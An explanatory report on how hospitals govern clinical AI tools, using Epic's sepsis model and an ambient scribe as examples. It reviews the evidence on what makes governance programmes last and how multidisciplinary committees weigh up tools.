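# What makes hospital AI governance programmes last: funding, executive sponsorship, accountability and integration with compliance

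## What a hospital AI governance programme does, and what it means for it to last

An AI governance programme is the people, rules, budget and records that a hospital or health system uses to review, approve, monitor and retire artificial intelligence (AI) tools. Some of these tools are predictive and use health record data to estimate a patient's risk or likely course, such as the chance that someone on a ward is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Others are generative, such as ambient scribes, which listen to consultations and draft clinical notes. A governance committee with members from several disciplines commonly reviews each tool and either decides on it or advises those who do. An executive sponsor, the senior leader who gives the programme its authority and budget, answers for it to the chief executive or the board.

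Hospitals already have arrangements like this for drugs, laboratory tests and implanted devices, backed by regulators, payers and accreditors. Kim, Boag and colleagues (2023), in *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 89 people, most of them from US health systems and their partner organisations, and concluded that AI had no comparable structure. Hospitals therefore have to do much of the checking themselves.

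### Why hospitals have to check for themselves

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some clinical software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, all of which software must meet to fall outside device regulation. It must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a pattern from a monitor. It must work with ordinary medical information about the patient or with medical literature. It must support a clinician's decision with recommendations. The clinician must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. Programs that warn of drug interactions or list treatment options for asthma can meet all four conditions.

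FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules for some borderline tools. One example is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, FDA still actively oversees it as a device. According to *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, the January 2026 revision lets more products reach the market without FDA review.

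Sepsis alerts fall on the regulated side of that line. FDA lists software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. Yet many sepsis tools have run for years as general decision support without FDA review, according to MedCity News (2026). It describes Bayesian Health's product as the first AI system for continuous sepsis monitoring to win clearance. FDA cleared the product on 30 April 2026 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026), when hundreds of US hospitals had long been using a different sepsis alert. Hospitals therefore cannot assume that a regulator has tested a tool just because it is on the market, or even because it legally counts as a device.

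Even a well-tested tool may work badly in a particular hospital. Predictive models are usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who does not. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, reported 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three independent studies covering 922,754 patients and found a combined AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, results across nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more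 sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. An average across hospitals is therefore a weak guide to how the model will perform in any one of them.

### One sepsis alert from discovery to retirement

Epic's model is a good running example because researchers have studied it closely. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and triggers an alert when the score passes a threshold. Epic released version 1 in 2018 and version 2 in 2022.

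The hospital first has to know that the alert exists. For *AI Governance in Health Systems*, Parker, Economou and Silcox worked with six US health systems that had established programmes and interviewed others. These systems find AI tools through their purchasing and IT offices, information campaigns and conversations with whoever buys software, but they still miss some. Upgrades are hard to spot because they can add an AI function to a product the hospital already owns. Epic's alert could well be missed because Epic already supplies the record system, so the purchasing office may never see the alert as a separate item.

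Staff then enter the alert in the AI inventory, the central register of AI tools in use. The entry gives the alert's purpose, its users and its tool owner, the named person responsible for it. It should also give the version, because versions 1 and 2 perform very differently and both are in use. As of August 2025, by Epic's own count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals ran version 2, while more than 100 organisations still ran version 1. Some of the health systems that Parker and colleagues spoke to were also registering tools that predated their programmes.

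The depth of review depends on a tool's risk tier, which is based on the harm it could do. A billing tool may need only registration. For an alert that prompts clinicians to give antibiotics, reviewers look at performance, privacy, legal position, effect on patient safety and fit with clinical work. Two details of Epic's sepsis model show why they should look beyond headline accuracy. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, although an antibiotic order usually means that a clinician already suspects infection. Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count has come back, so *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) had to exclude between 10 and 30 percent of sepsis cases at each site. Such details can be hard to get from vendors. People whom Kim and colleagues interviewed said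 that vendors often lacked the documents or would not share them.

Local validation means testing the tool on the hospital's own patients and workflows before relying on it. The usual method is a silent trial, in which the model scores real patients in the background and nobody acts on the result. This can take months. It can reveal that a hospital needs a different threshold from other hospitals using the same tool. Wong and colleagues followed version 2 through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The AUROC ran from 0.82 to 0.92, clearly better than version 1 at every site, but the threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases.

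By the same figures, about 41 of every 1,000 Michigan encounters involve sepsis. At the 60 percent setting, the alert catches roughly 25 of them and also flags around 160 patients without sepsis, so about one flagged patient in eight has the condition. This evidence has two limits. All four systems had tuned the model to their own historical data, so the results do not cover an untuned installation. The researchers also measured performance after the switch to version 2, because the hospitals depended on a working alert and could not silently test both versions side by side.

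Approving a tool therefore also means setting its alert threshold, deciding whether a nurse or a doctor receives the alert, and deciding what that person does next. Wong and colleagues modelled silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, which cut the volume substantially but could not make the remaining alerts more accurate. A programme can also reject a tool. In interviews by Kim and colleagues, hospitals reported dropping tools that cost too much, did not fit their systems or failed in a pilot.

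Once the alert is live, post-deployment monitoring checks its accuracy, use and effects. The main worry is drift, a change in performance over time caused by changes in patients, practice, data or the software. Drift can happen quickly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after it. The share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent, and daily alerts rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent. A monitoring team would have to investigate whether the model had become less accurate or the remaining patients were sicker, because the counts alone are not enough to determine this.

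A live alert can also distort the data used to monitor it. Researchers commonly identify sepsis cases from records of cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the model looks more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their results, though they found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch.

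A hospital moving from version 1 to version 2 is in effect installing a different model, with different inputs and a different threshold, so it needs to repeat earlier steps, including validation. Retiring version 1 then means switching off its alerts and making sure that no ward still depends on them. Many of the people Kim and colleagues interviewed in 2022 and early 2023 had never updated or retired a model. Retirements were rare, and included software built for the peak of the COVID-19 pandemic. Monitoring frequency ranged from round the clock to once every three years.

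*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews published up to February 2026. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring AI tools after launch, but evidence from tools in routine care was still sparse, and hospitals had few agreed thresholds for when to act. Some of the reviews probably draw on the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 25 independent reviews would be.

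### What "sustainable" means

In this report, a sustainable programme is one that still reviews new tools, checks those already in use and acts on what it finds years after launch, despite changes in staff, budget and technology. This definition is based on what a programme does and draws on implementation science, the study of how health services adopt new practices and keep them.

That field has disagreed for decades about what sustainability means. Moore, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2017), in *Developing a comprehensive definition of sustainability*, reviewed 209 articles on the subject and found that only 24 defined it. They combined those 24 definitions into one with five parts: after a defined period of time, the programme continues to operate, or individuals keep up the changed behaviour; either may adapt; and both continue to produce benefits. Of the 62 approaches compared in *Navigating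 the sustainability landscape*, 53 included continued activities in their definition, but only 27 included continued health benefits.

The stricter version makes more sense for AI oversight. A programme built to review sepsis scores will have to adapt, because it will eventually need to review an ambient scribe, whose errors are sentences in a note and don't show up in an AUROC. Benefit is harder to observe. Few hospitals could show that their oversight prevented a death, so the nearest visible sign of benefit is that the programme acts on its findings, for example by retuning an alert or switching it off.

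Moore and colleagues also distinguished the characteristics that define sustainability from its determinants. Measuring the defining characteristics provides evidence of whether a programme is lasting. Determinants, such as stable funding, may help or hinder a programme's survival, but their presence is not evidence that it is lasting, since a programme can have money and do no work.

The best-known instrument in the field measures factors that affect whether a programme lasts. In *The Program Sustainability Assessment Tool*, Luke, Calhoun and colleagues (2014) asked 592 managers and staff of 252 US public health programmes to rate their own programmes from 1 to 7. The final version has 40 items, five for each of eight domains: environmental support, funding stability, partnerships, organisational capacity, programme evaluation, programme adaptation, communications and strategic planning.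 Environmental support includes backing from leaders, champions and the public. The researchers removed a ninth domain, public health impacts, partly because it measured an outcome and they intended the tool to measure capacity.

The items within each domain correlate well with one another. Luke and colleagues had not yet tested whether a high score predicts survival, which they called the "ultimate validation challenge". They did compare scores with 205 respondents' ratings of how sustainable their programmes were. Of the eight domains, funding stability had the strongest correlation (0.67) and adaptation the weakest (0.32). Because the same people supplied both ratings, these correlations show what staff believe sustains a programme. All the programmes dealt with tobacco, obesity, diabetes or oral health, so the eight domains are only a sensible checklist for hospital AI.

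A committee, a maturity model and an audit are common substitutes for this definition, but each seems a weaker test of whether a programme lasts. A committee can continue after it has stopped serving its function; Kim and colleagues cite legal scholars' warning that private governance can produce "symbolic structures" that lend legitimacy without serving the public aim. A maturity model, which grades an organisation by stages, mostly records capacity at the time of scoring. An audit compares practice with a standard on a given date, and a hospital can prepare for that date. Certification can't yet show endurance either, because the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, launched its voluntary certification for Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH) only in June 2026.

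### Two hard cases

*The sustainability of new programs and innovations* recommends asking whether a programme's core elements survive, meaning those most closely tied to the benefits it was set up to bring. For a sepsis alert whose alarm rate can double within weeks, checking after launch is surely a core element. Suppose a committee has met every month for five years but has never checked a tool after approving it. It could have approved version 1 of the alert on Epic's reported accuracy and never learned how the alert performed on its own wards. Only the approval process has lasted, so by the functional definition the programme is not sustainable, however secure the committee is.

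A hospital whose quality department checks every AI tool once a year can have a lasting governance programme without an AI committee, provided the department also hears about new tools before they go live and can get a failing one changed or withdrawn. Otherwise, the hospital has only a durable inspection routine. Parker and colleagues found that governance structures vary widely while remaining effective, and that some health systems had added AI to their existing oversight of software and trained the people already doing that work. Even a sustainable programme can be too slow for its riskiest tools, however, and a yearly check could have missed the COVID-19 surge in alerts for months.

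### Four features that might make the difference

Four factors recur in advice to hospitals on making these programmes last: funding, executive sponsorship, accountability and integration with compliance. There is a plausible reason for each. Funding matters because monitoring costs return every year and grow with the number of tools, whereas enthusiasm and project money tend to peak at launch. Health systems told Parker and colleagues that oversight could not keep relying on volunteers.

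Executive sponsorship might protect the programme when it has to refuse a tool that a powerful department wants, or when budgets tighten. It also ties the programme to one person, who may leave.

Accountability matters in the years after a model is approved. Kim and colleagues heard that nobody was clearly responsible for looking after live models and that staff turnover was the biggest obstacle to keeping them in proper use. Naming an owner and a successor would address both problems, if the owner has time for the job.

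Integration with compliance would place AI checks in an office that already has staff, deadlines and a reporting line. That office keeps the hospital within the law, payers' rules and accreditation standards, and its schedule doesn't depend on interest in AI. Checks on that schedule are harder to forget, but they may shrink to whatever an inspector asks to see.

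## What the studies of many hospitals measured, and how far they can be trusted

The case for funding, executive sponsorship, accountability and integration with compliance rests so far on reasoning. Testing it requires evidence from many hospitals, preferably over several years. Researchers have interviewed staff at US health systems, surveyed their leaders and reviewed the published advice. Nobody seems to have published a study that follows the same hospital AI governance programmes for years, so nearly all the results describe programmes at a single point in time.

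### Two early interview studies

Kim and colleagues interviewed 89 people between April 2022 and January 2023. Seventy worked at partner organisations of the Health AI Partnership, which the researchers had launched in April 2022. Six of the partners were large academic health systems, including Duke Health and Michigan Medicine, and two others were Kaiser Permanente and the Mayo Clinic. Thirty-four of the 70 had technical jobs, 19 worked in operations, 12 in clinical roles and five in regulation. The other 19 interviewees were outside experts, most of them in bias, ethics or community engagement.

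The interviewers took each person through the life of an AI tool, from choosing a problem to maintaining the software. They sorted the answers under eight decision points:

1. Identify a problem and decide how urgent it is.
2. Work out what an AI product would have to do to help solve it, and whether to build or buy one.
3. Choose measures of success.
4. Design the workflow around the tool.
5. Test safety, effectiveness and equity in the intended setting, then go ahead or abandon the tool.
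6. Roll the tool out and train its users.
7. Monitor and maintain it.
8. Update it or take it out of use.

The first six decisions cover the work up to a tool's launch. Whether a programme lasts depends more on the other two, and Kim and colleagues could learn least about the eighth, because many interviewees had no experience of it and could only describe how they hoped to do it. The eight headings also come partly from the researchers, who organised the interview themes using a set of decision points they had sketched with designers from the consultancy IDEO.org in the summer of 2022. The headings are a useful guide to the work, but the study did not compare hospitals to see whether those that make all eight decisions keep their programmes longer.

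Nong and colleagues used a narrower sample for a study in *NEJM AI* (2024), interviewing 17 people at 13 US academic medical centres between October 2022 and January 2023. They found three types of governance, which Becker's Hospital Review describes in *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*. Centres with "well-defined" governance had explicit, thorough procedures for evaluating predictive models. Centres with "emerging" governance were adapting their existing processes for clinical decision support or electronic health records. Under "interpersonal" governance, one person decided whether to use a model, with no consistent requirements for evaluating it.

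The types differ in how much they rely on procedures rather than individual people. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, attribute the differences to each centre's resources and infrastructure. But money was evidently not enough, since Nong and colleagues found that even well-resourced centres struggled to identify and manage problems with predictive tools.

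The interviews captured a single period, so they can't show which of the three types of governance lasted. Interpersonal governance looks the most fragile, because one resignation could end it. At least nine of the 13 centres must have supplied only one interviewee, so the type assigned to a centre may partly reflect who happened to answer.

Both sets of interviews ended in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they describe how hospitals governed predictive models before they had much generative AI. Kim's group has since moved from describing governance to helping build it. For *Establishing organizational AI governance in healthcare* (2025), Kim, Hasan and colleagues worked with a large Canadian hospital system that was early in its use of AI, and interviewed staff to find its strengths, gaps and priorities. In 2026 the group published a general version of its method,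 which sorts the capabilities a hospital needs into people, process, technology and operations. *Establishing AI governance in healthcare delivery*, a summary of that work, reports that using the method in practice has helped formalise governance structures and policies. This is evidence that a hospital can set up a programme this way, but it doesn't show whether the programme will still be working five years later.

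### The same survey in 2021 and 2023

One survey does cover more than one point in time. Its respondents were members of the Scottsdale Institute, a non-profit network of US health systems that share practice in information technology. *Predictive Analytics Programs at Large Healthcare Systems in the USA* (Rojas, Rohweder and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of the non-academic members in spring 2021. *Artificial intelligence integration in healthcare* (Guleria and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of the whole membership in the second half of 2023, which kept six of the original questions.

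| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Health systems invited | 42 (non-academic only) | 65 (all members) |
| Replies | 25 (60%) | 32 (49%) |
| Had a team for predictive models | 16 of 25 (64%) | 17 of 32 (53%) |
| Had a dedicated budget | 6 of 25 (24%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |

Guleria and colleagues found no significant change in teams or budgets. (Their comparison gives 76 and 70 percent as the shares with a dedicated budget, but the counts in the two papers show that these are the shares without one.) The clearest shift was in the teams' membership, which included more experts in clinical informatics, operations and quality improvement in 2023.

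The teams may not have been stable, even though Guleria and colleagues found no significant change. The samples are so small that a simple 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the share of systems with teams runs from a fall of about 36 percentage points to a rise of about 15. The two groups also differ, because only the 2023 survey was open to academic systems. Guleria and colleagues compared totals without matching each system's answers across the two years. If five systems had disbanded their teams and five others had created them, the totals would be the same.

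The 2021 survey roughly indicates how old the programmes were. Of the 16 systems with a team or a responsible individual, 11 said that the programme had existed for five years or less, so at most five were older. A programme's existence does not show that it is sustainable, however, and only ten of the 16 said that the team's job included evaluating the safety and accuracy of algorithms already in use.

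Fourteen of the 16 systems also had a sepsis model in use. Combined with the previous figure, this means that at least four were running a sepsis model while their predictive analytics team had no responsibility for checking live tools. Another department may have checked them, as Guleria and colleagues suggest when they note a similar lack of attention to post-deployment accuracy in 2023, but neither survey established whether anyone did.

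*Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025), a later survey, covered 43 US health systems, again at a single point in time. Two of its authors had also worked on the 2021 survey.

### Many frameworks, few trials

In *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026) retrieved 10,175 records and found 19 frameworks for governing AI in health systems. Eight were for individual organisations such as hospitals, and the rest were for local, national or international bodies. Only six of the 19 came from studies that gathered their own data.

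All 19 frameworks call for multidisciplinary bodies, 18 include validation or evaluation, and 16 include monitoring and maintenance. These counts show what experts recommend, but even a common recommendation may not have been tested.

Alami and colleagues also scored each framework from 1 to 7 on five items. The implementability item covers feasibility, barriers, resource requirements, transferability and sustainability, so it is the closest of the five to a measure of whether a programme could last. Seventeen of the 19 frameworks scored 3 or less on it, and fourteen scored 3 or less on the methods behind them. Kim and colleagues' framework of eight decision points scored 1 for implementability and 37 percent overall, which put it in the bottom third. The framework by Parker and colleagues also scored 37 percent overall.

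These scores grade the information in a document, not how well the framework works. Duke University Health System's framework received only 2 for implementability, yet Hussein and colleagues report that it was already in operation and covered 52 models when Duke's researchers published it. The highest implementability score, 6, went to a framework from UW Health in Wisconsin, which Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) described in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*. Both accounts come from people inside the health system concerned, so they are closer to self-reports than to independent trials.

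Hussein and colleagues took the published recommendations a step further and turned them into a maturity model, the Healthcare AI Governance Readiness Assessment (HAIRA). Their abstract says that they reviewed 35 frameworks, while their results section counts 29 articles. HAIRA has five levels and seven domains:

- organisational structure
- problem formulation
- evaluation of outside products
- algorithm development
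- validation
- deployment
- monitoring

A hospital's weakest domain sets its level. To reach Level 3, for instance, it needs a named governance body with the right to make decisions, documented validation that includes checks on patient subgroups, and live monitoring with a way to report incidents. A hospital with everything except the monitoring stays at Level 2.

The weakest-link rule is sensible for judging whether a programme works. A committee that keeps good minutes but never rechecks the tools it approved can't earn a high level. Other parts of HAIRA are less suited to judging durability. Level 2 calls for an AI oversight committee, so on a literal reading a hospital whose quality department does all the checking would stay at Level 1, however reliably it did the work. The upper levels also favour wealthy hospitals, because Level 4 requires advanced computing infrastructure and AI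 research teams. A small hospital could check every tool it owns for a decade and never reach Level 4. Hussein and colleagues derived the levels from the literature, so a high level describes what a hospital has in place, and it is unknown whether it predicts that a programme will last.

The newest framework draws on more input from practitioners. Freeman, Wang and colleagues set out the plan for it in *Developing an AI Governance Framework for Safe and Responsible AI* and had completed 43 interviews by March 2025. The finished version, *From Principles to Practice*, combines the interviews with a scoping review and a document analysis. It appeared in *BMJ Digital Health and AI* on 24 September 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's website (2026). It includes a checklist for reviewing AI tools, and the accompanying *AI healthcare governance framework* offers three pathways for hospitals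 with different digital capacity.

The researchers describe the framework as validated, meaning that they took it to workshops with stakeholders and applied it to example AI tools. This showed that people could use the checklist and that it identified risks, which is more than most frameworks have been shown to do. However, the validation did not test long-term use, and a hospital might find the checklist too much work once it has 60 tools to review and the person who championed it has left.

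*Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations*, a scoping review of 77 frameworks for acute care, found that nobody had evaluated whether any of them made AI safe and responsible. Only 15 included an oversight mechanism such as a governance committee.

*The real-world impact of artificial intelligence ethics frameworks* (2025) used a looser standard and found more studies, 16 in all. It looked for research on ethics frameworks that healthcare organisations had put to use, some of them as the basis for new governance structures. Five of the studies were preliminary trials of guidelines, five were case studies, five were implementation studies and one was a comparison of cases. The reported effects were qualitative improvements in process, such as greater trust in AI. Some organisations have therefore tried frameworks and liked the results, but evidence that a framework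 makes care safer or keeps a programme going is missing.

The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation, part of the New South Wales public health service, warns in *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation* that many of its suggested solutions are "theoretical, advocated by subject matter experts or policy-driven". A hospital may still be right to follow such suggestions, but it would be relying on informed opinion.

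### Why these results can't show what makes a programme last

Nearly all the figures above come from what people reported about their own organisations. In 2023, Guleria and colleagues asked for a reply from the person at each health system who knew most about its AI governance, and 13 of the 32 respondents were chief medical information officers. They know the subject well, but they may be assessing their own work. A respondent who says that the team evaluates live algorithms could mean a monthly report, a written policy or one check the previous year. A researcher could find out which by reading the monitoring records. Interviews carry the same risk, and Kim and colleagues explicitly asked about both current practice and aspirations, which interviewees can mix together in their answers.

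Most respondents also came from large, well-equipped organisations. In the 2021 survey, 16 of the 25 health systems had ten or more acute care hospitals. Rojas and colleagues said their sample probably gave "the most optimistic estimates" of how organisations manage predictive tools. A rural hospital with one data analyst may have fewer tools to oversee and a shorter chain of command, but losing that analyst could end its monitoring. Researchers cannot tell from a sample of academic centres which of these effects is stronger.

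Programmes that have closed are even harder to find. A team that no longer exists has nobody to answer a survey about why it closed, and a health system with nothing to report has less reason to reply (33 of the 65 invited in 2023 did not). Suppose 100 hospitals launch programmes and 60 are still working five years later. A researcher surveys those 60 and finds that 45 of them, or 75 percent, had an executive sponsor from the start. This result can't show whether sponsorship helped, because it would be the same however many of the 40 failed programmes had a sponsor. If 30 of the 40 had one, the share is also 75 percent among the failures, and sponsorship made no difference. If only ten had one, then 82 percent of sponsored programmes survived, compared with 33 percent of the others.

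Even a survey that included failed programmes would need to account for hospitals' wealth. Hospitals with high operating margins are more likely to evaluate predictive models locally, according to *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025), the Association of Health Care Journalists' account of a *Health Affairs* study. Rich hospitals can also pay for better staff, newer software and more nurses. If their programmes last longer and their patients do better, governance might be the reason, or the hospitals' wealth might explain both.

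A programme's success can also lead to its funding and sponsorship, rather than result from them. A programme that survives its first few years has had time to prove useful, and a finance director may give it a permanent budget for that reason. A survey in year five would then find that lasting programmes tend to have dedicated budgets, although the budget came after the success. Sponsorship can follow success too, since senior leaders tend to attach their names to things that are going well. Statistical adjustment can help account for differences in wealth if the sample is large enough, but it can't show from a single survey which came first, the success or the support. Rojas and colleagues tested whether systems with more than 2,000 beds were more likely to have a team. They found no significant difference, but with only 25 systems and no adjustment for other factors, they could have missed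 a large one.

None of the 16 studies of ethics frameworks in use demonstrated a direct effect on patient safety or any other health outcome. This is partly a measurement problem. People told Kim and colleagues that they found it hard to measure what an algorithm contributes by itself, because it is usually introduced together with new treatment protocols, follow-up care and changes in who does what. If a hospital can't separate the effect of its sepsis alert from the effect of its new sepsis protocol, it will find it even harder to isolate the effect of the committee that supervises the alert. Governance may still help patients, but there is no evidence yet for a claim such as "funded programmes save lives".

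### What would show that a feature makes programmes last

A convincing study would enrol every new programme in a region or hospital network at launch and record its budget, sponsor, tool owners and place in the organisation. It would then follow all of them for perhaps five years, including those that closed, merged with another department or became inactive. Researchers could then see whether programmes had these features before they succeeded or gained them afterwards, and the results would include the programmes that failed.

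The researchers would also need a measure of survival that a committee can't meet just by holding meetings. Each year they could ask for three records: the new tools the programme reviewed, the checks it ran on tools already in use, and what it did when a check found a problem. A programme with no entries in the second record for two years would count as failed, whatever its members said. The third record is harder to interpret, because a year without any action could mean either that the tools were fine or that nobody looked hard enough. An outside reviewer could recheck a sample of tools to find out which was true.

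A study also needs enough programmes to detect a difference in survival. Suppose that 80 percent of programmes with a dedicated budget survive for five years, compared with 60 percent of those without. By the standard calculation, a study would need about 80 programmes in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. The Scottsdale surveys reached far fewer. The American Hospital Association's information technology survey is easily large enough, since ONC, the US government's health IT office, reports usable answers from 2,425 hospitals in 2023 and 2,080 in 2024. Linking each hospital's answers from year to year would be an inexpensive first step, although the answers would still be self-reported.

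Even studies that followed programmes from launch would struggle to separate the effects of funding, sponsorship and accountability, because a well-run hospital is likely to have the budget, the sponsor and the named owners all at once. Researchers would need cases in which one feature changed for reasons unrelated to how well the programme was doing. For funding, a foundation with more applicants than money could choose recipients by lot. Hospitals won't assign executive sponsors at random, but researchers could compare programmes before and after a sponsor retires or leaves for other reasons unrelated to AI. The best opportunity to test integration with compliance would be a rule that took effect at some hospitals a year or two before others. The Joint Commission's RUAIH certification won't serve this purpose while it remains voluntary, because the hospitals that apply are likely to be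 those whose programmes were already good.

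## How committees combine clinical, technical, legal and ethics expertise

Experts agree more about who should sit on a governance committee than about most other parts of AI oversight. All 19 frameworks that Alami and colleagues reviewed call for a multidisciplinary body, and large US institutions seem to have followed that advice. In a survey of 36 medical research institutions by Idnay, Xu and colleagues (*Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, 2025), 29 reported that a cross-functional committee led their decisions about generative AI.

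This agreement doesn't show that a mixed committee makes better decisions or lasts longer than a narrow one. Still, some effects of membership are easy to foresee. A committee without a nurse may never ask who responds to sepsis alerts overnight. If a committee relies on one interested member to raise fairness, it will probably stop discussing it when that person leaves.

### What each discipline contributes

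The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, brought together leaders from ten health care organisations to develop practical advice. IHI's *AI Governance* recommends that committees include members from medical informatics, clinical leadership, law, compliance, safety and quality, data science and bioethics, along with patient advocates. Parker and colleagues also found finance and human resources staff on some committees.

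Doctors know the decision a tool is supposed to change, so they can judge whether a sepsis alert, for example, would prompt anything the ward team wasn't already doing. Nurses know how the data came to be in the record because they enter much of it. *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* (Cary, Russell and colleagues, 2026) argues that this helps nurses judge which data are reliable enough to build a model on. A nurse may know, for example, that one ward writes down its breathing rates in a batch at the end of the round, while a data scientist would see only plausible numbers.

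Data scientists test whether a tool performs as its vendor promised, overall and in particular groups of patients, and plan how to detect drift. IT staff check whether the tool will work with the hospital's record system and what happens when the connection fails. Security staff look for ways an outsider could gain access.

The work of lawyers and privacy officers overlaps, but lawyers read the contract and ask which laws apply and who is liable for an error, while privacy officers trace what happens to the patient's data. *AI Governance in Health Information Practice* gives the example of a tool that summarises clinical documents. Before it goes live, reviewers check what data go in, where the vendor stores them, whether the system logs who has looked at them, and whether the summaries could corrupt the record. Finance staff ask whether the promised saving will appear in a budget.

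Ethicists ask who would be harmed if a tool worked as intended. An interviewee in *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024) described a model that predicted which patients would miss their appointments, which a clinic could use to double-book those slots. Patients who use wheelchairs or have no transport are among the most likely to miss appointments, so when they did come, they would have to compete for a double-booked slot. The interviewee's team noticed this by asking which patients the model would pick out, after a check for race or religion among its inputs had not raised the concern.

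Not every committee member needs to know much about AI. Batchelder and Dale's *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional* describes a committee at North Country Hospital, a small rural hospital in Vermont, that mixes enthusiasts with people who had hardly used AI. The enthusiasts explain what is possible, and the newcomers ask how a tool would work in a real clinic and what could go wrong.

### An ambient scribe comes before the committee

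Suppose a hospital's outpatient doctors want an ambient scribe because they are tired of typing notes in the evening, and a vendor has offered a three-month trial. Each committee member has a different question.

| Member | Question | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Does the draft note match what happened in the consultation? | A sample of drafts that clinicians have checked against the recordings |
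| Nurse | Who will deal with tasks that the draft leaves out or gets wrong? | Observation of a clinic during the trial |
| Data scientist | Does the tool make more errors for some patients than for others? | Error rates by language, specialty and type of visit |
| IT and security staff | Where do the recordings go, and who can open them? | A map of the data flow, a security test and access logs |
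| Lawyer | Which recording laws apply, and who is liable for a harmful error? | The law in each place where the hospital has clinics, and the contract |
| Privacy officer | How long does the vendor keep the recordings, and may it reuse them? | The contract's data terms and proof of deletion |
| Ethicist | Can a patient refuse without getting worse care? | The consent script and the arrangements for patients who say no |
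| Finance officer | What will it cost after the trial, and what will the hospital save? | The full price, and time spent on notes before and during the trial |
| Patient | What would I want to know before agreeing? | Patients' reactions to a plain description of the tool |

A satisfaction survey is not enough to answer the doctor's question, because a scribe's errors can read smoothly and a tired doctor could sign a note containing one. Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, found a similar error in a related tool that summarises records. A nurse had noted that housekeeping staff had turned over a room, and the tool reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". The system's chief executive described the error at an American Hospital Association meeting, according to the association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026).

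The data scientist has to choose carefully which visits to test the scribe on. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners (GPs), reports clinically significant errors and particular concern about complex or multilingual consultations. If the hospital tests the scribe only on short visits in English, it will get a reassuring average result but learn little about the visits most likely to go wrong.

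Committee members are most likely to need each other's expertise on questions of consent. In early 2025, doctors at North Country Hospital already asked patients for consent to a human scribe, but they weren't sure that this covered an AI scribe that stored recordings on a vendor's servers. They asked the hospital's ethics committee, which recommended telling patients about the AI scribe and getting their verbal or written consent. It also recommended setting up a dedicated AI group, because similar questions were about to arise elsewhere. The new AI committee then decided what form the consent would take and made sure that patients could opt out.

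A lawyer can't replace an ethicist when a committee decides whether to ask patients before recording a consultation. *Beyond human ears* points out that legal requirements for recording conversations vary from place to place, so a hospital might be legally free to record in one clinic without asking and still decide that it ought to ask. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* found that some people opposed the use of AI under any circumstances, which is a good reason to plan for refusals from the start.

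A trial can settle disagreements about facts. Suppose the doctor thinks the drafts are accurate enough, but the data scientist doubts this for patients who speak through an interpreter. The committee can approve a trial in two clinics that includes interpreted visits. It should agree beforehand on the error rate that would stop the rollout, because after three months of getting home on time, the doctors will have a strong reason to find the errors tolerable.

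Disagreements about values are harder to settle because no trial will show who is right. Suppose the vendor offers a discount if it can keep the recordings and use them to improve its product. The finance officer wants the discount, but the privacy officer objects that patients agreed only to a written note. The committee could ask patients for separate consent to the second use, negotiate the clause away, or reject the vendor. CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, faced a vendor that couldn't meet its requirements on the use of patient data while they were renegotiating a scribe contract. CommonSpirit's 25-member committee ended the relationship.

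If the members still can't agree, the decision should go to a person or group the hospital named in advance. A checklist for British health care providers in *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* sends unresolved disagreements to the organisation's clinical safety or digital governance group. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) also recommends spelling out escalation routes and decision-making authority. Who should hold the final veto depends as much on executive authority as on expertise.

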